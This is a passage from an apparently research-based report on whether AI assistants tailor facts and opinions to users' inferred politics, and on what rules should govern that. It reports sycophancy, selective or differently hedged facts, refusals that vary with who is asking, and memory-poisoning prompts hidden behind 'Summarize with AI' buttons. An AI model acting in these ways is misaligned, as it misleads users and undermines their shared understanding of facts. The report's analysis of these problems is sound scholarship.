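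These questions ask for opinions, such as whether the United States should give Israel military assistance. A model could change its rating while giving both users the same facts about the war, or keep its rating while selecting different facts. The study did not measure either.

### Who does the model think is asking?

A model may infer who wrote a question even when the question doesn't describe the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. For the 500 questions that divided the parties most, they changed only the asker's stated identity. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another described the asker as a progressive Democrat.

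| Stated identity of the asker | Share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker was a conservative Republican. The models moved about eight times as far to the right as to the left, measured by the distance between their answers and the voters'. A model that already agrees with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has less room to move left, which explains part of the difference.

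Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that models assume a user leans left when the user's identity isn't stated. When they asked models who was probably asking, 94 per cent of responses described a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer the person wanted to hear, models chose the more Democratic option 75 per cent of the time if no identity was stated, compared with 87 per cent for the progressive Democrat and 19 per cent for the conservative Republican.

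A model's stated assumptions may not reflect how it reached its answer. The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous, because it could be read as a request for a conservative view. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since the models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no political identity. But the ambiguity could have increased the movement to the right.

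POLI-SHIFT found the opposite imbalance. In six of the eight models with enough data, describing the user as liberal moved the answer further than describing the user as conservative did. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers moved 0.46 points for a liberal user and 0.16 points for a conservative one. The two studies may conflict because they used different starting points. In POLI-SHIFT, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured shifts from answers to a user described as politically neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured theirs from answers to a user with no description. If models assume that an undescribed user leans left, calling the user neutral would already move the answer to the right and leave more room for a liberal label to move it back.

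In both studies, a stated political identity changed the opinions a model expressed. Neither provides a reliable estimate of how much the opinions would change in everyday use, where people seldom state their party before asking a question.

### Who gets an answer?

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used more natural conversations and treated engagement as a result in itself. He ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. In most, the user revealed an opinion through small talk over seven messages, such as thoughts about how to vote, then asked a question like "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The abortion conversations had five types of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and Timoneda repeated each version 50 times with each system.

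He counted an answer as a refusal whenever the system did not present a view as its own, even if it described both sides at length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers and scored those that took a position, from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). He also tested both of these systems, but his main results were the same when he used either one as the only judge.

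| System | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Average position with strongly liberal users | Average position with strongly conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | Too few answers | Mixed |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 8.2 | 0.1 |
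| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | None | None |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answers shifted towards the user's politics. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but offered strongly conservative users a compromise. DeepSeek usually declined to take a side, but when it took one, it gave the two groups almost opposite answers. Grok's positions ranged from a moderate one for liberals to a near-total ban for strong conservatives. Gemma never took a position.

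Claude Opus 4.8 rarely took a position except with strongly conservative users, and with them it took positions on both sides. These users had called for an abortion ban with no exceptions, and Claude's replies to that statement all argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition in which the embryo implants outside the womb. Claude may have been more willing to state a view because it had something to correct, but the experiment does not test this.

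In POLI-SHIFT, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a different pattern in another Claude model. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no usable rating on the first attempt for 25.5 per cent of questions from conservative users, 16.2 per cent from liberal users and 11.9 per cent from neutral ones. That test used a single multiple-choice question instead of a conversation. Models from the same company therefore don't necessarily engage with the same groups, and the test's format may affect which groups get an answer.

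A response that Timoneda counts as a refusal can still give the user facts. Gemma's first response to the abortion question was usually a long account of both sides, and two people who read the same account would have the same facts to start from, even though neither learned the model's opinion. But Timoneda did not check whether the accounts were the same for each type of user.

DeepSeek and Mistral declined to take a position in about three quarters of their final answers on abortion, but their earlier replies had already leaned towards the user. After the user's last statement of opinion, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 on the same scale for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, while Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Scoring only the final answers would make most of these conversations look neutral.

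### Do settled facts stay the same?

On questions with a well-established answer, most of the systems hardly changed what they told different users. Timoneda asked them whether humans are the main cause of climate change and whether it is a serious threat. A score of 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus. For GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average scores for answers to strong sceptics and to people who strongly accepted the evidence differed by less than 0.2 points. Because a position on these climate questions is largely a factual claim, this result is better evidence of a shared factual baseline than any result on abortion.

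The systems were even firmer about Nazism. Every system answered that Nazism was evil, both to users who claimed that history judges the Nazis too harshly and to users who expressed no view, and none refused to answer.

When Timoneda asked the same six systems whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all of them leaned towards the user's preference, so their firmness on politics does not come from a general inability to adapt. He concludes that political restraint is a policy that varies with the topic. He observed only the systems' answers, so the policy may be a deliberate choice by the companies or a side effect of training.

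The next table compares the systems on two scientific questions and two political ones. It shows how far the average position moved towards the user with each step along the five user types, such as from strong to moderate sceptic. The averages leave out refusals.

| System | Safety of vaccines | Climate change | Abortion | Catalan independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 (only ten answers) |
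| GPT-5.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.53 | 2.25 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | No positions | No positions |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Claude, GPT-5.5, Mistral and DeepSeek mostly give different users the same answers on settled facts, but their positions on contested questions change. Grok is an exception, because its answers on vaccine safety varied almost as much as its answers on abortion. The vaccine figures are somewhat less certain than the others, since only GPT-5.5 scored those answers.

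On climate change, Grok averaged 6.8 with strong sceptics and 8.4 with people who strongly accepted the evidence. Most of its answers to sceptics acknowledged that humans are the main cause but played down the danger. About a quarter described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Grok's answers moved closer to the consensus each time the user pressed for a direct reply, so sceptics who accepted the first answer were likely to get a less accurate one than those who persisted.

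Gemma failed in a different way, by often taking no position on climate change when it answered sceptics. It took one in only 52 to 58 per cent of those answers, compared with at least 96 per cent of its answers to other users. Sceptics, who most needed the established answer, were therefore the least likely to get it. Timoneda still counts Gemma among five systems that held firm on climate change. The positions it did take barely varied, so an average that ignored refusals would make it look almost perfectly consistent.

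The Meta study described earlier is another reason for caution, because user profiles made models more likely to leave doubtful factual claims unchallenged. Timoneda asked about famous scientific and moral questions, on which training is probably strongest. A model whose answers on climate change stay the same whatever the user's politics may still fail to challenge an obscure claim about a local reactor.

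Some parts of a subject can also be settled while others are contested. In POLI-SHIFT, changing the loaded terms moved answers about climate policy by 0.80 points. This doesn't conflict with the firmness Timoneda found, because the POLI-SHIFT questions were mostly about what governments should do. Someone who accepts that humans are warming the planet can still oppose a particular tax or subsidy.

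The most heated topics do not always show the largest shifts in answers, either. Changing the terms in questions about immigration shifted answers by only 0.28 points, the smallest effect of the ten topics, compared with 1.10 points for the war in Gaza. The difference may partly reflect how loaded the chosen terms were.

Whether a model gives different users the same facts seems to depend less on how controversial the topic is than on whether an obvious set of figures exists. In ConsistencyAI, answers about the trade deficit were the most consistent, scoring 0.92. Answers about the crime rates of illegal immigrants, a bitterly disputed subject, came second at 0.88, and answers about housing costs came last at 0.82. Banyas and colleagues point out that the US government publishes standard monthly figures for the trade deficit, whereas housing data vary by region, type of transaction and period.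 Many accurate facts could answer a broad question about housing, so two users can easily get different ones even if the model isn't tailoring its answers to their politics.

Contested questions also involve settled facts. People disagree about whether abortion should be legal, but its medical risks and the current law in a given place are matters of fact. A model could give liberal and conservative users different opinions but the same facts, or it could support each opinion with different facts. Timoneda scored the positions but not the supporting facts, so his results on abortion are compatible with either.

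The behaviour can also change between versions of a model. Timoneda had collected the same abortion conversations from Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before he tested Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it moved strongly towards users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still moved towards conservatives. Grok 4.3 was also the only system whose answers about gun control followed the user's views on abortion, although the user had not mentioned guns before. If each refusal counts as a neutral 5, the overall average is 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3, so a test that reported only the average would have missed most of the change.

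## Should everyone get the same facts?

Researchers who compare a model's answers to liberals and conservatives usually count it as a failure if the facts differ. But some people think users should be able to choose a slant, others doubt that one set of facts can suit everybody, and others want different answers for children or people in danger.

### The case for a shared baseline

The main argument for giving everyone the same facts is fairness. If an AI leaves coal out of its answer to an opponent of nuclear power, that person can't complain, because nothing in the answer reveals the omission. People who know little about a subject are the least likely to notice a gap and depend most on the answer. The Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, quoted in CJR, warn that people who turn to AI to find the truth may end up "insulated from the truth" and surer of their mistakes.

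Public debate also needs shared facts. Suppose a town votes on a new reactor. Residents can agree about the death rates of coal and nuclear power but vote differently, because some worry more about waste and others about the climate. If half of them have read only about accidents and the other half only about coal smoke, each side will think the other is ignoring the obvious. Shared facts also make mistakes easier to fix, since an engineer who spots a wrong figure has found an error in what the whole town was told.

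One objection is that free societies have never had a shared baseline of facts. Conservative and socialist newspapers choose different facts about the same reactor, and few people would force either to print the facts the other chose. It isn't obvious why an AI should have to meet a stricter standard.

Defenders of the baseline can reply that a newspaper's slant is public, and its readers know which paper they bought. But an assistant can slant its answers in opposite directions for two people who both think they are consulting a neutral source. In a Northwestern University study that CJR describes, all twenty interviewees preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

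### The case for the user's choice

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should start from a "middle stance" but that users should be able to "push it pretty far". If a user wants it to be conservative, he said, "it should reflect you". The underlying principle is that adults already choose their own newspapers, churches and advisers, and a company that denies them the same choice in an assistant imposes its own politics. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls this emphasis on user choice "user sovereignty".

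Many people choose a slant when they can. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) offered 293 Americans a choice of two chatbots for checking political headlines. One drew on left-leaning news sites and the other on right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Among liberals, 89 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75 per cent of moderates, while 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

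Both chatbots were usually right. Across two experiments, the left-leaning one correctly labelled 88 to 91 per cent of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 per cent. Both did better on false headlines. Both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which probably made their verdicts more similar than their other sources alone would have.

Letting users choose a slant is difficult to justify when it affects facts, because people can't knowingly give up a fact they have never heard of. Someone who asks for a conservative assistant may want conservative opinions on energy policy without realising that the assistant will also leave out a study on power prices that weakens the conservative case. Supporters of user choice can answer that a slant need not change which facts the assistant gives. Altman spoke of a stance, and a model can argue for or against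 new reactors while giving the same death rates. A user who wants only one side's facts can ask for "the case against nuclear power", and will then know that the answer is incomplete.

### Requested and inferred slants

The argument from choice applies only to slants that the user requested. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ChatGPT's list of the world's biggest problems seemed to follow the user's stored opinions on other subjects, although no user had asked for a conservative or liberal list.

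*AI Pandering* examined this in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Other models played users who had political views but never named their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, recommended different news sources to different sides, and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. The same claim about vaccines could therefore include "probably" for only one of a liberal and a conservative user.

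A request in the same message as the question is easy to identify, but a setting from last year is harder to interpret because the user may have forgotten it or never meant it to apply to medical questions. Withdrawing the setting may not work. CJR reports that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced when Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology tested chatbot memory in July 2025.

Some stored preferences don't come from the user. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described more than fifty prompts that 31 companies had placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If a reactor manufacturer did this, the assistant might later favour its claims as though the user had asked it to. An assistant that lets users choose a slant therefore needs to record who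 made each choice.

### The pluralist case

Pluralists object to a single baseline. Answering any question means choosing from thousands of true statements, and the choice depends on what someone thinks matters. A Japanese reader might find an account of nuclear safety absurd if it barely mentioned earthquakes, while a Polish reader might care more about replacing coal. Whoever writes the core claims decides whose concerns count as central, and AI companies are mostly American or Chinese.

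*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate different views.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What it might do when asked whether to build more reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | Sets out the main positions for every user |
| Steerable | Reflects a particular perspective faithfully | Answers as an environmentalist if the user is one |
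| Distributional | Matches the spread of views in a population | Supports new reactors in 60 per cent of its answers if 60 per cent of the population does |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a single reasonable answer "may be selected idiosyncratically or in a biased fashion", and a model can avoid this by combining the reasonable answers in one response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training even a small model to do this. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), personalisation is a form of steerable pluralism because the model adopts a particular user's values.

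The best objection to pluralism is that it is much more convincing for values than for facts. People can reasonably disagree about whether to build reactors, but not about whether coal kills more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Overton pluralism, in which an AI presents the range of reasonable views, is also compatible with a shared baseline, since every user can get the same range.

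The pluralist can reply that someone still has to decide which views are reasonable and which facts to put first. No wording of the baseline avoids this. But a personalised answer involves the same decisions, and the model makes them separately for each user, where nobody else can check them. People can at least read and dispute a common list of core claims. If the list is short, one answer can still discuss the earthquakes and another the coal plants.

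Limits of this kind still leave room for a good deal of personalisation. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules, in which governments set restrictions that apply to everyone, companies add their own, and users adjust the model within those limits. Either governments or companies could set the core claims, although many people would be uneasy about a government writing them.

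### The case for protecting some users

Suppose someone who has told an assistant about suicidal thoughts asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. A nursing student who asks the same question may need the number, but many people would want the assistant to withhold it from the first person, because death is irreversible, while the person can look up a missing fact later. Similar reasoning applies to calorie targets for someone with an eating disorder, or to graphic descriptions of injuries for a child.

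A system may withhold facts from people who don't need protecting, as Claude 3 Opus did with the Iranian user who asked about nuclear power. Someone who once mentioned depression might likewise stop getting direct answers about the side effects of antidepressants. If users learn that they get less information after sharing such details, they may hide facts the assistant needs to keep them safe.

Defenders of protection can answer much of this objection by having the assistant limit what it withholds and say what it has left out. It can omit the fatal dose but still explain that an overdose may cause fatal damage before the person feels ill, and that they need emergency help at once. That warning is a core claim, and the person at risk needs it more than the student does. The hardest cases are those where the dangerous detail is itself the answer. The assistant must then either give the two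 users different facts or withhold the answer from the student too.

### What if the shared answer is wrong?

If one system tells everyone the same thing, its mistakes reach everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, summarises the concern that when many institutions use the same model, their errors coincide and they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

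A small calculation shows how large that benefit can be. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.99

If five advisers are each wrong on one question in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about one question in a hundred. If all five repeat what the same model told them, they are all wrong on the same one question in ten.

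People follow a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong. In He and colleagues' experiments, trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the chatbots correctly called it true, and fell by about the same amount when they wrongly called it false. Trust in a false headline rose less, by between a quarter and half a point, when they wrongly called it true.

This is a strong argument for having several independent AI systems, but a weak one for a single system that gives different users different answers. Personalised errors aren't independent. If a model slants its answers to please opponents of nuclear power, its mistakes will tend to exaggerate the danger for all of them, and an opponent who checks with like-minded friends will hear the same mistake again.

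In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the wider worry about everyone relying on one algorithm, mainly in hiring. They reject several common objections but accept that a single algorithm loses the "wisdom of crowds". They propose combining many different algorithms into one system, which can perform at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt this is always practical. They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. A company could have several unrelated models check each core claim in a reference answer before giving it to everyone, and could correct an error for all users at once.

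### Does tailoring help correct false beliefs?

Another objection to giving everyone the same facts is that a standard leaflet cannot answer each person's particular reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

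The tailoring in this experiment is mostly compatible with giving everyone the same basic facts, because the chatbot responded to doubts people had stated themselves. If a liberal and a conservative both doubt the moon landing because the flag seems to wave, the chatbot can tell them both that a rod along the top held it out.

Later experiments examined what had changed people's minds. Believing that the messenger was an AI doesn't seem to have been essential, because *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* blamed past failures partly on corrections that were "too generic".

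*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total of 2,193 Americans, that removed one component at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the AI's response.

| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First (GPT-4) | The usual conversation | 10.9 points |
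| First | A conversation meant to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| First | Persuasion without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |
| Second (GPT-5.2) | The usual conversation | 14.6 points |
| Second | A single tailored message | 11.8 points |
| Second | A conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 points |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the effect, so most of the benefit didn't require a conversation. But every version with facts addressed the participant's own theory, and nobody got a standard fact sheet about that theory. The experiments therefore show that relevant evidence matters, but not how much personalisation adds.

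*Effects of debunking interventions on endorsement of alternative medicine* (Fasce, Rosales-Trabuco et al., 2026) made that comparison directly, using text written by people. The 167 Peruvian participants believed to some degree in egg cleansing, a ritual in which a healer rubs an egg over the body to draw out illness. Some read a general rebuttal, some read rebuttals of the two reasons they found most convincing, and some read nothing. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the reasons for egg cleansing fell by 0.65 points after the general text, 0.54 after the tailored one and 0.12 with no text. Neither text clearly reduced belief in the ritual itself. Readers trusted the tailored text's author more, perhaps because the text also expressed sympathy for their concerns.

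A larger trial also found no advantage for tailoring. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, assigned 1,297 parents to a government text about the vaccine, one of two chatbots, or nothing. The chatbots knew each parent's main reason for not vaccinating their child. The government text raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, and the chatbots raised it by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, only the government text still had an effect, and it was modest. The chatbots differed from the text in format as well as tailoring, and none of the options increased reported vaccinations.

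Evidence from political persuasion supports the same conclusion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference in persuasiveness between a generic message from GPT-4 and one written for the individual, in experiments large enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found, in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, that personal information added only 0.43 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect, while telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29.

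Not all the findings agree. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a study in which a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people better than human opponents did, and suggests that results differ because researchers personalise in different ways. Still, an assistant can probably achieve most of the corrective effect by answering the user's claim, without using a profile of the user.

Persuasive conversation can also spread falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theories as effectively as it lowered it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The value of tailored correction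 therefore depends on whether its facts are accurate, which is a reason to settle the facts before adapting anything else to the user.

### Do personalised answers polarise people?

There is little direct evidence that personalised answers polarise users, and the best related experiment found the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging probabilities. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the choice with an AI or decided alone. Discussion with the AI narrowed the gap between the final choices of participants who had leaned in opposite directions, by 0.22 standard deviations.

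This happened even though the AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even a sycophantic AI may mention something the user hadn't considered, and that seems to have outweighed the flattery. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but still didn't widen it compared with no AI. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted polarisation.

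These were mostly economic choices, so the experiment provides little evidence about how months of personalised answers affect beliefs about vaccines or nuclear power. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models did not change attitudes but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which a version of GPT-4o designed to moderate people's views on American support for Ukraine reduced polarisation compared with one designed to confirm them. The effect was weaker but still present a month later. It is unclear from this comparison whether the confirming version made people more extreme or left their views unchanged.

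The *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch is more optimistic. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he reports that all the leading chatbots he tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions. But as UnHerd points out, language models simulated his users, so the analysis can't show how real people respond.

A convincing test of whether personalised factual answers polarise people would give some people those answers and others ordinary ones for several months, then compare their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues used a short version of this design with 992 people over five days, but the conversations were about relationships. Repeated use, rather than personalisation, explained most of the change in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. A study of polarisation would need the same kind of control group to separate the two effects.

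The fairness argument still applies even if personalisation does not polarise people, because a reader who never learns about coal deaths is worse off.

### Where the views really conflict

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the matter is settled. None of the four views requires an assistant to give a conservative and a liberal different death rates for coal. There is more room for pluralism about the effects of very low doses of radiation, which are less certain, and about whether to build more reactors, which depends partly on values. The existence of a scientific dispute can itself be a core claim, in which case the assistant may not resolve the dispute differently for each user.

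An AI can be justified in giving a one-sided argument or a conservative opinion when the user asks for one, but not when it guesses from their vocabulary that they want one, because the user hasn't chosen it. People who value user sovereignty should therefore object to slants based on such guesses at least as strongly as people who want a shared baseline of facts.

The remaining question is whether users can see the difference. If an answer is headed "From a conservative perspective, as you requested" and links to the standard answer, the reader can judge what the slant has changed. This works less well when the AI withholds details from a child or someone in crisis, because linking to those details would defeat the purpose of withholding them.

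The views conflict most sharply when only some of these conditions hold. Suppose a user chose a conservative setting a year ago, has forgotten about it, and now asks whether low doses of radiation are dangerous. The question is partly unsettled and the user did once ask for a slant, but nothing on the screen mentions the setting. A defender of user choice could say the setting still applies, while a defender of the shared baseline would say the user now expects a neutral answer. Showing the setting beside the answer would let the user decide whether it should still apply.

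## How could the rule be written down?

AI companies publish rules for how their models should answer questions, and the US government has set some for the models it buys. Most of these rules describe what one good answer looks like. A shared factual baseline also needs a rule about how answers to different users may differ, because a model could tell half its users that nuclear power is safe and the other half that it is dangerous, and still be neutral on average.

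### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The two lowest matter most for personalisation. Changing a user-level rule takes an explicit instruction, but a hint in the conversation or the user's history can be enough to change a guideline.

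Two of the user-level rules concern facts. The first is to be objective, which includes giving each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. The second is not to mislead people, either by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out facts that would significantly change what they believe. OpenAI also commits that personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override a rule above guideline level.

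Together, these rules have the following consequences when someone asks whether nuclear power is safe.

| What the model has to go on | May it give a one-sided answer? |
|---|---|
| A stored note that the user opposes nuclear power | No |
| Hostile wording, such as "How can they still claim these reactors are safe?" | No |
| The request "Give me only the case against nuclear power" | Yes |
| A custom instruction to answer as an environmentalist | Probably, since the user wrote it |
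| A hidden instruction from the company that runs the app | Usually, but not in ChatGPT if the slant would stop users from forming an informed opinion |

The last row leaves a large gap. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the person using the app may not know about the instruction. A reactor manufacturer could likewise instruct the chatbot on its website to take one side without visitors knowing.

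The rules leave a smaller gap around refusals. OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so a user cue could override it. A separate rule forbids the model to avoid controversial topics in pursuit of its own agenda, but a model that avoids a topic because it has inferred the user's politics may not have an agenda. It is therefore unclear whether these rules would forbid a model to take no position on climate change with sceptics, as Gemma tends to do.

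OpenAI rewrote the document a year later and announced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity is still the default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The limit on personalisation also seems to remain, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found no change in the group of commitments that contains it.

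The new version also has a section on memory and other context, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should not use information about the user merely because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. If a pupil once asked for arguments against a reactor for a school debate, the model should therefore not record that the pupil opposes nuclear power.

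These rules come closer to a shared baseline than any others discussed here, but they still apply to one answer at a time, so two objective answers of 150 words can contain different facts. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The Model Spec is also a target that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

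### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has a standard of "political even-handedness", under which Claude should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement (Fortune, 2025). This standard compares viewpoints, not users. Claude could meet it by writing equally thorough essays for and against nuclear power, and still leave coal out of its answer when an opponent of nuclear power asks a neutral question.

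Two other Anthropic texts fill some of that gap. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers on political topics. *Claude's constitution* counts it as deception when Claude deliberately creates a false impression through true statements or selective framing. That would cover the opponent's answer if the omission of coal were deliberate, but a model may leave it out without anything resembling an intention.

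In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*, the changes companies make will probably reach their public products. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documentation from sellers and a way for users to report biased answers.

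The order covers political judgements that developers build into a model, except those that the user prompts or can readily see. If "prompts" means "explicitly requests", the exception matches OpenAI's. If a judgement also counts as prompted when anything in the input leads the model to take a side, a model that tells every user what they want to hear could comply.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover differences between users? |
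|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Objective answers unless someone explicitly asks for a slant | Partly: personalisation may not override objectivity, but two objective answers may contain different facts |
| Anthropic's even-handedness | Equal treatment of opposing political views | Only indirectly |
| US order of July 2025 | Truthful, neutral models for federal agencies | No, it concerns bias that developers build in |

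### A rule for pairs of answers

The rule below is this report's own, not any company's policy. It combines OpenAI's distinction between requests and guesses with the argument from Grice that a true answer can mislead by leaving things out. It applies whenever two people ask the same reference question.

| Kind of difference | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | Reading level, length, language, units, examples, order of explanation, and detail beyond the core claims | The child reads about a kettle and the engineer about a pressure vessel |
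| Allowed only with a relevant circumstance or an explicit request | Facts that apply to one user's situation, an argument for one side, or an answer from a chosen perspective | The resident learns where to find iodine tablets |
| Never allowed | False statements, missing core claims, different certainty about the same claim, a different verdict on the same evidence, or a refusal based on identity | The opponent reads nothing about coal |

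The central requirement fits on one line. Let *r*(user) stand for the user's relevant circumstances and explicit requests. For two users A and B who ask for answers of the same length:

if *r*(A) = *r*(B), then core claims(question, A) = core claims(question, B)

The model may change almost all of its wording in response to a user's name, dialect or political opinions. It breaks the rule if it changes the core claims for any of these reasons, even if every sentence is true.

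The rule needs to limit how far a model can vary the order of explanation, because a model could include coal in the opponent's answer but mention it only in half a sentence at the end. A simple limit is that each core claim gets at least a full clause of its own in the main text, and the model may not move it to a footnote or replace it with an offer to say more, whatever cues the user gives.

Some people word the same question differently. "How can they still claim these reactors are safe?" contains a premise that "Is nuclear power safe?" does not. The model should treat both as the same question, address the premise, and then give the same core claims. OpenAI has moved in this direction. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

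The rule has to state openly that protecting vulnerable users is an exception. A model may withhold a dangerous detail from someone in crisis if it discloses the omission and still gives the core claims. Age can also justify some differences. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the *Model Release Notes* list what the model should refuse to take part in, such as violent immersive roleplay and substance misuse. Nothing on that list would justify giving a teenager a different account of reactor accidents.

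### Choosing the core claims

A claim belongs on the list if the evidence supports it well and leaving it out would noticeably change what a typical reader concludes. For example, all six findings together gave a 50 per cent chance that the new reactor near the resident's home would open on time. The court case belongs on the list because leaving it out would double the odds from even to 2 to 1, raising the chance to 67 per cent.

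The test should group claims that rest on the same evidence and measure what changes when the whole group is dropped. If two newspapers report the same court case, dropping either report changes nothing, because the reader still has the other. If the reports were tested separately, both would fail, and the answer would leave out the court case.

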